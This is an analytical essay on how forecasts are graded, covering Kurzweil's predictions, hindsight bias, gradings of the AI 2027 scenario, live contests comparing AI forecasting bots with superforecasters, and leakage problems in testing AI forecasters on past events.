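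Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation. He argues that if one passes in 2033, he will lose the bet but his vision will still be "essentially correct", because sceptics expected it to take centuries or never happen. He is right that a pass in 2033 would count against those sceptics. But he also says that he took up forecasting to time his own inventions, since most inventions fail because of bad timing. A four-year error matters for that purpose, because an inventor who relied on his forecast could launch a product four years too early.

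A regular delay is easier to forgive, because the client can correct for it. Todd found that people would have done pretty well by assuming that AI company leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true. Forecasters can also allow for delay by giving a probability for each of several dates. Someone who says 30% by 2029, 50% by 2033 and 70% by 2040 has made three forecasts that can be scored.

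The "nearly happened" defence is harder to check, and experts tend to apply it only to their misses. An expert who wants partial credit for forecasts that almost came true should also accept less credit for correct forecasts that almost failed.

A related problem is that graders know what happened. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), gave students in Israel a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students didn't learn how it ended. Each of the others read one of four endings, presented as true. All the students then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been.

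| Ending | Students told no ending | Students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurka victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Across this and three other stories, learning an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Learning the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" seemed more relevant to students told that the British had won than to students told that the Gurkas had won.

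In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. They still overestimated what they would have known. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones.

Fischhoff studied hindsight bias in probability estimates, but it could also make someone grading the wording of predictions too generous or too harsh. A vague prediction may seem to have clearly described what happened. Armstrong warned his volunteers that "two mighty towers will fall" sounds in hindsight like the attacks of 11 September 2001, though a reader in 1999 could have taken it in many other ways. A correct prediction may also seem too obvious to deserve credit, so he told them not to mark predictions down for being trivial.

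### Old long-range forecasts

Kurzweil's record is unusually good material by the standards of long-range forecasting. Open Philanthropy's reviewer searched for past forecasts of ten years or more, hoping to learn how accurate they tend to be, and found that very little could be learned from them. The reviewer gave no percentage for how many could be graded. But the search did not turn up a single study that scored a large and varied set of such forecasts without serious flaws. (Tetlock and colleagues published their 25-year results later.)

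Many of the old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast is. Another from the same year was that a central data store with "wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991. That could have come true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions.

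Other forecasts are precise but still hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources, but neither had a figure for that year, and it is also unclear where a city ends. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to grade, because scientists kept measuring the level the same way.

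Almost none of the forecasters stated how confident they were. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time gets a Brier score of 0.25 if she gave each one 50%, but 0.41 if she gave each one 90%. Without the probabilities, nobody can tell whether she was well calibrated or badly overconfident. Kurzweil's 2009 predictions also lack stated probabilities.

Open Philanthropy also commissioned a study of old forecasts, but found its results hard to use. The study treated every forecast as a claim about the year something would first happen, which led to some odd verdicts. The reviewer advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

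### Remedies and their costs

Most of these problems have to be fixed before the outcome is known. Kurzweil and Kapor negotiated elaborate rules for their Turing test, so Kurzweil can say in advance exactly what would make him lose. Such rules take time to write, and they can lead forecasters to choose less important questions. Open Philanthropy's staff state most of their forecasts about grants imprecisely, because the most important factors are very laborious or nearly impossible to define precisely.

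When the wording can't be made precise, forecasters can predict what a named judge will decide. One question on Metaculus asked whether two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear energy by the end of 2018. It named two people to decide the answer and three physicists to vote if those two disagreed. This might work for conceptual advice too, but judges cost money and may be unavailable years later. Forecasters would also be partly predicting the judges' psychology.

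Independent graders remove the bias of forecasters who grade themselves, but they need time and knowledge. Only nine of the 18 people who offered to grade Kurzweil's predictions for Armstrong finished any of the work. Graders may also agree too readily with whatever they read. One of Armstrong's readers suggested testing this by showing half of the graders "X will be ubiquitous" and the other half "X will not be ubiquitous". If 60% of each group call their version true, at least 20 of the combined 120 percentage points come from the wording or the graders' generosity.

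Time-stamping stops forecasters from rewriting their predictions, but they could still time-stamp 1,024 different sets of guesses and reveal only the best. To prevent this, forecasters have to announce beforehand where all their predictions will appear, and leave the misses there.

### Recent gradings of AI predictions

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. By July 2026, newer data had raised this figure to about 75%.

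The figure depends on how one averages. A plain average of all 15 numerical predictions gives 75% and the median is 84%, but averaging within each category first gives between 58% and 66%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the less flattering category figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought deserved less weight. They published both sets of figures, so readers can choose differently.

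They also had to decide which version of their prediction to grade. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error. They disclosed the error, but someone who had relied on the graph would reasonably call the prediction a miss.

A forecast's grade is easier to interpret when other forecasters answered the same question. *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. Respondents to the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed were also too optimistic, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%. The survey's median forecast for the leading companies' total revenue was about half the actual figure, while *AI 2027* forecast $18 billion for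 OpenAI, whose actual revenue was about $20 billion. The scenario's error on programming was therefore common, but its revenue forecast was unusually good.

The descriptive parts of the scenario are harder to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo call several passages broadly accurate, and admit that one was already true when they published it. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and they now estimate a lead of zero to two months. A reader on the AI Futures Project blog asked how they could grade the lead without saying which company was ahead.

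A record kept by an outsider has similar difficulties. *AI 2027 tracker: one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) follows 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario and counts 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, but only 14 of those are confirmed. The tracker's owner writes that most of the predictions about AI's capabilities are running behind, yet labels only four of the 53 "behind" and 13 "emerging".

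Outside graders can also reinterpret a prediction to the forecaster's disadvantage. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known forecasts by August 2026 and marked four as misses. One miss was the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger's evidence is that the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase is a good reason to reject the advice, but it doesn't show whether the software read scans better than people did. The ledger also selects what it calls the loudest predictions, so its hit rate of one in five is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general.

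The State of AI Report has graded its own predictions every year since 2019 and never edits them after publication. Its overall record is 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The report rightly warns readers to be suspicious of the partial hits, because the score can depend heavily on how they are counted. It graded its ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses, which is a score of 20%, 45% or 70% depending on whether a partial hit counts as zero, half a point or a full point.

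The report's latest predictions, from October 2026, end with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether the prediction can be graded, that it does not define AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, asked its panel about AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person. Unless the report's forecasters publish a definition before the year is out, they will choose one when they can already see which definitions would make them right.

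## Live contests between AI forecasters and skilled humans

Kurzweil could decide what his predictions meant after he knew how they had turned out. Contest organisers prevent this by writing the questions and resolution criteria themselves, collecting a probability from everyone by a deadline, and keeping wrong forecasts in the record. Since 2024 two organisations have run such contests to compare AI systems with skilled humans. In the latest results, the best systems and the best humans score too closely to say which is better, at least on the kinds of questions that can be used in a contest.

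### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench in rounds of 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program writes from templates and public data such as share prices, interest rates and counts of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. For each market question, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their answers are due.

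AI systems enter at different times and face different questions, so their plain Brier scores aren't comparable. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the benchmark's code to explain the adjustment. On market questions, the program subtracts the squared error of the market's own price on the day forecasts were due. If the market said 30%, a system said 20% and the event didn't happen, the system scores 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. Zero means as good as the market, and negative is better. The leaderboard then shows

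Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(C + s)),

where s is a forecaster's average adjusted score and C is the market's average squared error across all the resolved questions. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and someone who says 50% to everything gets about 50. The overall score is the average of the two halves.

The human baseline is a group of 39 superforecasters who answered one round of questions on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved.

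### How FutureEval works

Metaculus runs FutureEval, which has a leaderboard of well-known AI models, tournaments for "bots" (automated forecasters) built by outside developers, and hand-picked professional forecasters to measure them against (*FutureEval*, 2026). In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus gave 173 bots 297 questions that it later scored, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Each question stayed open to the bots for 90 minutes. Ten professionals had three days for each of 99 of these questions and could discuss them with one another. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

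Metaculus compares a team of professionals with a team of ten bots. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happens, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professional team's probability).

If the bots forecast 60% and the professionals 70%, the bots score −15 if the event happens and +29 if it doesn't. Metaculus picks the ten bots by their results on questions the professionals did not answer, so the luck that helped a bot get picked doesn't inflate the team's score, as it could if the same questions were used for both.

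Both contests use only questions about events that haven't happened yet, because nobody can fully rule out leakage on past ones. In a review of its own and other research, Metaculus (2026) distrusts several early claims of superhuman forecasting because they were based on questions that had already resolved. Using live questions delays results, so a new system waits 50 days to join ForecastBench's main leaderboard.

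### Inside an AI forecaster

The simplest Metaculus bots search the news, then give a language model the question, the resolution criteria and a page of instructions. The model has to state how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be yes, and one way it could be no. It does this five times, and the bot submits a combined forecast.

Cassi AI's system led ForecastBench in July 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries for them, and discards irrelevant or outdated pages. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

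Search seems to matter most to an AI forecaster's accuracy. When the makers of the AIA Forecaster turned off its search in a live test, its Brier score became 3.6 times as large (higher is worse). The choice of search engine makes little difference, but in an autumn 2025 survey of bot makers, prizewinners used more sources than the others.

The evidence for sub-questions is weaker. In Metaculus's spring 2026 survey, bots that used them tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.24. Metaculus tested 33 features this way. Four were significant at the 5% level, when one or two would be expected by chance, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

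A long search fills the model's memory with old results. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) had an agent keep a running summary of its probability, the evidence on each side and what it still needed to find out. This raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points with one Google model and 2.0 with another, but did not help an OpenAI model. Murphy tested the method on past questions, with several safeguards against leakage.

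Averaging several forecasts helps because the squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. If two runs give 60% and 80% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while the squared error of a 70% forecast is only 0.09. The gain is larger when runs disagree more. On market questions, separate runs of Murphy's agent typically differed by about 9 percentage points without the running summary and 3 with it, so averaging would cut the Brier score by roughly 0.01 without the summary and 0.001 with it.

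Including poor forecasters in an average can make it less accurate. Wilson reports that in summer 2026 the ten best bots almost tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The last step is recalibration. Developers compare a system's old forecasts with the outcomes and fit a correction, usually

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b,

where p is the original probability and p′ the corrected one. With b = 0 this is the same formula the Good Judgment Project used to push forecasts away from 50%, though a may also be below 1, which pulls them back towards it. On yes-or-no questions from early 2025, Metaculus found that recalibration improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016. Murphy found no clear gain with the better Google model, which may have needed less correction.

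Many developers also limit how extreme their bots' forecasts can be. Suppose a bot forecasts 99.9% and its developer caps the forecast at 98%. Under Metaculus's logarithmic score, the cap lowers the bot's score by 1.9 points when the bot is right and raises it by 300 when it is wrong. The cap improves the average score if the bot is wrong more than about once in 160 such forecasts. Misread rules and mistaken units can easily cause that many errors. One developer lost 80 points on a single question because of a units bug.

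Together, all of this machinery improves a bot's forecasts considerably. In autumn 2025, the five best bots beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus equates that lead to about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

### Results up to December 2026

The table shows the bot team's average score against the professionals. A negative number means the professionals were more accurate.

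| FutureEval round | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

(The last interval is a calculation from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson gives.)

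A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A score of −1.25 means they gave it about 1% less. The improvement within one year is far too large to be chance, but the further change between spring and summer 2026 could easily be due to chance.

Individual professionals still have a small lead over individual bots. They took nine of the top ten places on a combined leaderboard in spring and six in summer, including the first four. The professional team did better on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots won, they tended to win by more.

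ForecastBench has produced similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the leading systems were less accurate than superforecasters. It found no statistically significant difference for Cassi's system (p = 0.41), two from xAI (p = 0.16 and 0.15) or one from Google DeepMind (p = 0.14). Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

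A third contest, the Metaculus Cup, lets bots and the public compete on about fifty questions a season. Preseen's bot came third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer cup, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, nevertheless compares these results to exhibition matches. Luck plays a large part over fifty questions. Only two of the humans in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, and another Preseen bot had dropped to 40th.

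### Is the human benchmark fair?

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with humans who answered once in 2024. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that those humans faced many questions under severe time pressure and did not work in teams, although teamwork had made forecasters more accurate in the Good Judgment Project. The company estimates that about eight of them answered each question, whereas even its most basic service uses at least 16 forecasters.

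The objection is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not seem to have published results by early December.

FutureEval is a better reply than the institute's statistics because its professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same weeks and can discuss them. There too, the result is close to a tie. In July, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cited FutureEval as evidence that humans were ahead "by a large margin". That was true of the four rounds to mid-2025, but the two rounds since then don't support it.

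The published ForecastBench scores can also be misleading. In April 2026 superforecasters had a Brier Index of 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system had 75.8. By August the superforecasters were at 75.6 and Cassi's system was at 76.6. The superforecasters' forecasts hadn't changed, and their adjusted score s was still −0.0173. Their index fell because the market's average error C rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions resolved, which lowered everyone's index. Most of the reversal therefore comes from the fall in the superforecasters' index rather than a rise in the leading AI's, although an AI system has to improve to keep the same index while C rises.

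Another objection is that most of the resolved questions are short-range. ForecastBench's questions cover periods from a week to ten years, but only the shorter ones have had time to resolve. FutureEval's spring questions all resolved by the end of May. Good Judgment raises this objection against AI, but it applies equally to human forecasters, so a tie on short-range questions gives no reason to prefer either side on long-range ones.

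### Copying the market

ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price, so a system can score well by repeating it. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus therefore tested 527 entries, including the superforecasters, against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Without the correction, two did significantly better: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017). Most of the 527 were clearly worse than the market and had little chance of passing the uncorrected test by luck, but Dominus estimates that 90 might have matched the market. The uncorrected test wrongly declares such a forecaster a winner 2.5% of the time, so about two of the 90 would be expected to pass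 by luck.

Dominus's correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, the second with twice that, and so on. Cassi's p-value of 0.004 is about 40 times too large to pass.

Dominus argues that an uncorrected test is still appropriate for both entries, because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, because the Forecasting Research Institute chose them as its benchmark before it had any scores. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out in July for leading the same leaderboard. A test without this problem would use only questions that resolved after July.

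The test is also harder than Dominus suggests in writing that no entry beat the price it was shown. The adjusted scores compare entries with the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later. On 3,175 questions, the later price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the earlier one 0.084. An entry that copied the price it was shown would appear to lose by nearly 0.008, so some of the 442 losing entries may have done no worse than copying it. On raw scores, 69 of the 273 leaderboard entries did better than copying the earlier price, though some of them will have been lucky.

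Even so, there is little evidence that AI systems add much information to market prices. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting firm Vaticinus Research, covers 25 ForecastBench rounds. It finds that the amount of information that frontier models add to the price stays near zero, while superforecasters add at least ten times as much. On past questions, Murphy's agent clearly beat a baseline of market prices and base rates overall, but its lead on market questions alone could have been due to chance.

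*Not So Fast* describes a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. The AI system did about as well as the market but, by its own account, relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the AI put it below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but since all three had considered a cut very likely, the result is weak evidence of who forecasts best.

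Copying a good market price is sensible for anyone who only wants an accurate probability, and some superforecasters did it too. One wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. The copying matters more to a client whose question no market has priced. ForecastBench's own simple models, which have no access to news, scored 68.1 with the market price. Without it they scored 51.5, barely better than answering 50% to every question. Systems with search should do much better than 51.5, but their ForecastBench scores on market questions don't show how much better.

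### How many questions does it take?

The spring FutureEval result was −1.25, give or take 3.62, on 99 questions. This implies that the score on a single question varied with a standard deviation of about 18 points. The number of questions n needed to detect a true gap d between two teams is roughly

n = 7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ d)²,

if one wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level.

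| True gap per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 26 |
| 5 points | 103 |
| 3 points | 287 |
| 2 points | 646 |
| 1.25 points | 1,655 |
| 0.26 points | about 38,000 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. A season of about a hundred shared questions could reveal a gap like the one in 2025, but detecting a difference of 2 or 3 points between two teams takes several hundred. Nobody would ever detect a true gap as small as the summer result, but hardly anyone would need to know about a gap that small. The summer scores seem to have varied more than the spring ones, which would roughly triple the numbers in the table if both rounds had a similar number of shared questions.

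The table also applies only when both teams answer the same questions. Murphy found that differences in question difficulty account for 62% of the variation in scores. When two forecasters share questions, most of that variation cancels out, so 100 shared questions are about as informative as 260 separate ones. The humans and AI systems on ForecastBench don't share questions. Adjusting for the market's error recovers part of the lost precision, but the human round's 57 resolved market questions are still a small sample.

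Individual bots are even harder to rank than teams. The average scores of the top ten bots in the spring ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, and the confidence interval around each was about 8.5 points wide. A client choosing between the first bot and the tenth would learn very little from their ranks.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially teams of humans using simple automated tools. They think that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and that skilled humans are already close to the limit of accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes the prediction and calls it "a great test case" for whether AI will far surpass humans at other skills.

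Their reasoning can be expressed in Brier scores. If every event in a contest has a true chance of either 30% or 70%, a perfect forecaster would expect a score of 0.21, and a human who is always ten points off would expect 0.22. No machine could expect to beat that human by more than 0.01. But if better research could show that half of the 30% events were really at 5% and the others at 55%, the best possible score on those events would fall from 0.21 to about 0.15, and a machine could beat the human by much more. Nobody knows which case fits geopolitics better.

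The results so far fit Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction of a tie, but they also fit the view that AI has reached the human level and will go on to surpass it. The blog's author expects a good idea of which is right by July 2027 and a decisive answer by July 2028. If bots kept gaining 0.9 points a month, as Metaculus estimates for the underlying models, they would be about 10 points ahead after a year, and a single season could show that lead. If progress stops near the human level, the answer will take longer, because each tied season only narrows the range of leads that AI might have.

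Unlike the current contests, a fair test would define "meaningfully" before the results come in, perhaps as 5 points per question, and would use only geopolitical questions. FutureEval also covers sport, space and petrol prices, and bots did relatively well on numerical questions in spring. A fair test would also need at least a hundred geopolitical questions to detect a 5-point lead, and more if the scores vary as much as they did in summer.

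The organisers would also have to decide which tools the humans may use. In an experiment with 991 people, access to an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24 to 28%. If the professionals consult the same models that run the bots, that may partly explain a tie between the two teams. Kapoor and Narayanan allow only simple tools, so testing their prediction requires a human team without frontier models. A client may care more about a team that uses these models, because its results would show whether human forecasters still add anything.

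### What the contests leave out

Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which means traders are nearly certain of the outcome. People tend to seek advice on questions with less certain answers. Good average accuracy can also hide biases on crowd platforms. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some highly consequential areas.

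Deciding what to ask is part of a strategist's job, but neither contest tests this skill because the organisers choose the questions beforehand. In Good Judgment's own trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data, had ambiguous criteria or missed the political context. Metaculus had to annul 30 of its 327 spring questions, so writing good questions is difficult for humans as well.

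De Neufville points out that, as in intelligence work, decision-makers find it hard to act on a single probability. The donor considering a fund to fight the common cold wants to know which of its projects deserves the money, but neither contest scores that choice. Many such questions take the form "what happens if we do this?" Answering them requires conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists among the abilities researchers still need to test.

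The contests include no conceptual questions, because these have no resolution date. An AI system could top both leaderboards without anyone having tested its judgement of research agendas.

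## Testing AI forecasters on past events

A developer who changes a bot during a live contest waits months to learn whether the change helped, and by then the news, the questions and the rival bots have changed too. Pastcasting, which tests a bot on questions that have already been resolved, takes hours. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes running an agent through 1,907 such questions for about $2,000. Every version of the agent faces the same questions and web pages, so small differences become measurable. On 1,810 shared questions, the company could measure a lead of 0.010 to within about 0.003, on a scale like the Brier score.

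The questions can be about wars, crises and policy choices. FutureSearch's earlier sets include questions on Gaza diplomacy, Iran's nuclear programme and court cases. In principle, an examiner could go back much further and ask what a model would have advised before a famous decision. These tests depend on the model having no information about what happened, which is surprisingly hard to ensure.

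### How the answers leak

The model may have read the outcome during training. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's knowledge, but they mean it as a warning about stale answers and don't guarantee that nothing later got in. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a GPT-4o model with an official cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it knew of no meeting. When they first told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. (It may have guessed, because the press was already discussing a visit in October.)

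Search engines are a bigger problem. Most can limit results to pages from before a given date, but website owners edit old pages, and the engine ranks results by their current relevance. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return later information. For each of 393 resolved questions, they searched Google for pages from before the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. One question from November 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch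 another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023, and a 2016 article with a link beside it to news of a launch in December 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by what it omits. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and mentions no war reveals that there was none by 2024.

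El Lahib and colleagues then tested a model on 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 when it was given clean pages and 0.108 when it was given pages that leaked heavily. Google had returned the answer for all of these questions, so the effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller. But the best systems often differ by only 0.01 or 0.02, so even a tenth of this effect could change their ranking.

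A forecaster can sometimes infer the answer to a question from the fact that it has already been resolved. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040. The same problem arises if an examiner in 2025 reuses an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have been resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. Flaws like this affected at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. Examiners can avoid them by using only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the day of the test.

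Questions written from news reports can also give away their answers, because newspapers report what happened. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on such questions. Without any documents, it picked the right answer from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

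A system can also score well because it happens to suit the period it is tested on. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin, which decides whether every question in a long test has a one-third or a two-thirds chance of a yes. A forecaster who honestly says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who gambles by always saying two-thirds expects 0.222 if the coin falls one way and 0.333 if it falls the other. The gambler's average of 0.278 is worse than the honest forecaster's score, but the gambler still wins about half the time. If many systems enter and some gamble each way, a gambler will usually come first. In a test on American politics in 2025, the hidden coin would be the 2024 election. A developer can unintentionally build such a system by keeping every change that improves the score on questions from one period. Testing on several separate periods would expose this.

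### Telling a model to forget

Knowledge from training can still leak into a model's forecasts when it is told to ignore everything after a certain date, which is the simplest safeguard. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. Some questions had resolved before any of the models' training cutoffs and the rest after all of them. The models averaged a Brier score of 0.11 on the old questions and 0.24 on the new ones. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, scoring 0.232 and 0.243, so the models' advantage on the old questions came from knowing the answers.

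The researchers then told the models to use only what people knew before 2023. This closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between old and new questions. Despite the instruction, one model gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, on the grounds that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified the accession.

Most leaks were harder to see than that. An automated check found no later facts in 98.8% of the explanations written by models trained to reason at length. But these models still had a gap of 0.097 between old and new questions, compared with 0.067 for the others. An examiner therefore can't rule out leakage by reading a model's reasoning. The instruction worked worst in politics and geopolitics, where it closed only a third of the gap, compared with 91% in business. Famous events are probably the hardest for models to ignore, and they are also the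 ones an examiner of strategic advice would most like to use.

### Claims that didn't hold up

In September 2024 researchers at the Center for AI Safety announced that a system built on GPT-4o was a superhuman forecaster. On 177 past Metaculus questions it had a Brier score of 0.0934, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). Danny Halawi, who had built an earlier AI forecaster, tested the system on other questions and could not reproduce the result. The system's score also depended on a statistical correction that the researchers did not apply to the crowd's forecasts. Without the correction, the system scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

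Other early claims are doubtful but not refuted. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its makers acknowledged some leakage, and their live test covered only 64 questions and compared the system with market prices instead of superforecasters. The systems that nearly tied in the live contests of 2026 were much newer, so those contests aren't evidence for any of these earlier results.

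### Freezing the evidence

A better fix is to save web pages before anyone knows the outcome. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse et al., 2025) stored tens of thousands of pages for each question and let agents search only those. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz et al., 2026) describes the benchmark's second edition. An automated system wrote its questions in autumn 2025, while they were still open, and resolved them in January 2026. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026), an expert checked 100 of these questions by hand. The paper estimates that about 4% of the questions were flawed and that the system resolved about 5% wrongly.

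This archive can still leak a little information about later events. It chooses which stored pages to show by running a live Google search and discarding any results it hasn't stored, so pages that later events made prominent may appear first.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) avoids this by ranking pages using only older text. Its benchmark, FABench, has an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before 1 July 2026. Agents can also search the live web, where a second model reads each page and withholds any that contain later information. The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement agents got from searching, so most of it came from research and not from leaks.

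For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved results from four commercial search services every two days while the questions were still open, and later gave the models those saved results. When they reran the same searches after the questions had settled, with date filters on, the results came close to stating the outcome for up to 92% of questions. Switching search services changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, which was more than the difference between the models. Rankings of forecasting systems may therefore partly reflect which search service each system uses.

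| Benchmark | Questions | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench to the Future 2 | 1,417 | October to December 2025 | Best single agent 0.130, FutureSearch's combined system 0.119 |
| Bench to the Future 3 | 2,386 | From late April 2026 | Best single agent 0.120, FutureSearch's combined system 0.116 |
| FABench | 287 | From July 2026 | Best agent about 0.173; leading agents level with the market on 54 questions |
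| ForecastGym | 150 | From September 2026 | Every model less accurate than the market |

The scores are Brier scores or close equivalents, and they aren't comparable between rows. On Bench to the Future 2, anyone who knew the base rate could have scored about 0.20.

FABench and ForecastGym reach different conclusions about whether AI forecasts as accurately as prediction markets. One likely reason is that FABench's agents choose their own searches, while ForecastGym's models read the results of recorded searches. FABench also has only 54 market questions, too few to rule out a moderate gap in accuracy between AI and the markets. On geopolitical questions, searching gave FABench's agents little or no benefit on average, perhaps because much of the coverage consists of competing predictions.

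A fifth benchmark, *FutureSim* (2026), replays 88 days of news in order from a collection of 7.36 million articles and blocks all access to the live web.

Filters on live searches let through a little information from after the forecast date. Murphy used four layers of protection and still found such information in about 1.5% of the remaining search results. If these leaks were spread randomly, an agent that read 50 results per question would see at least one leak on 53% of questions, though many of those leaks wouldn't reveal the answer.

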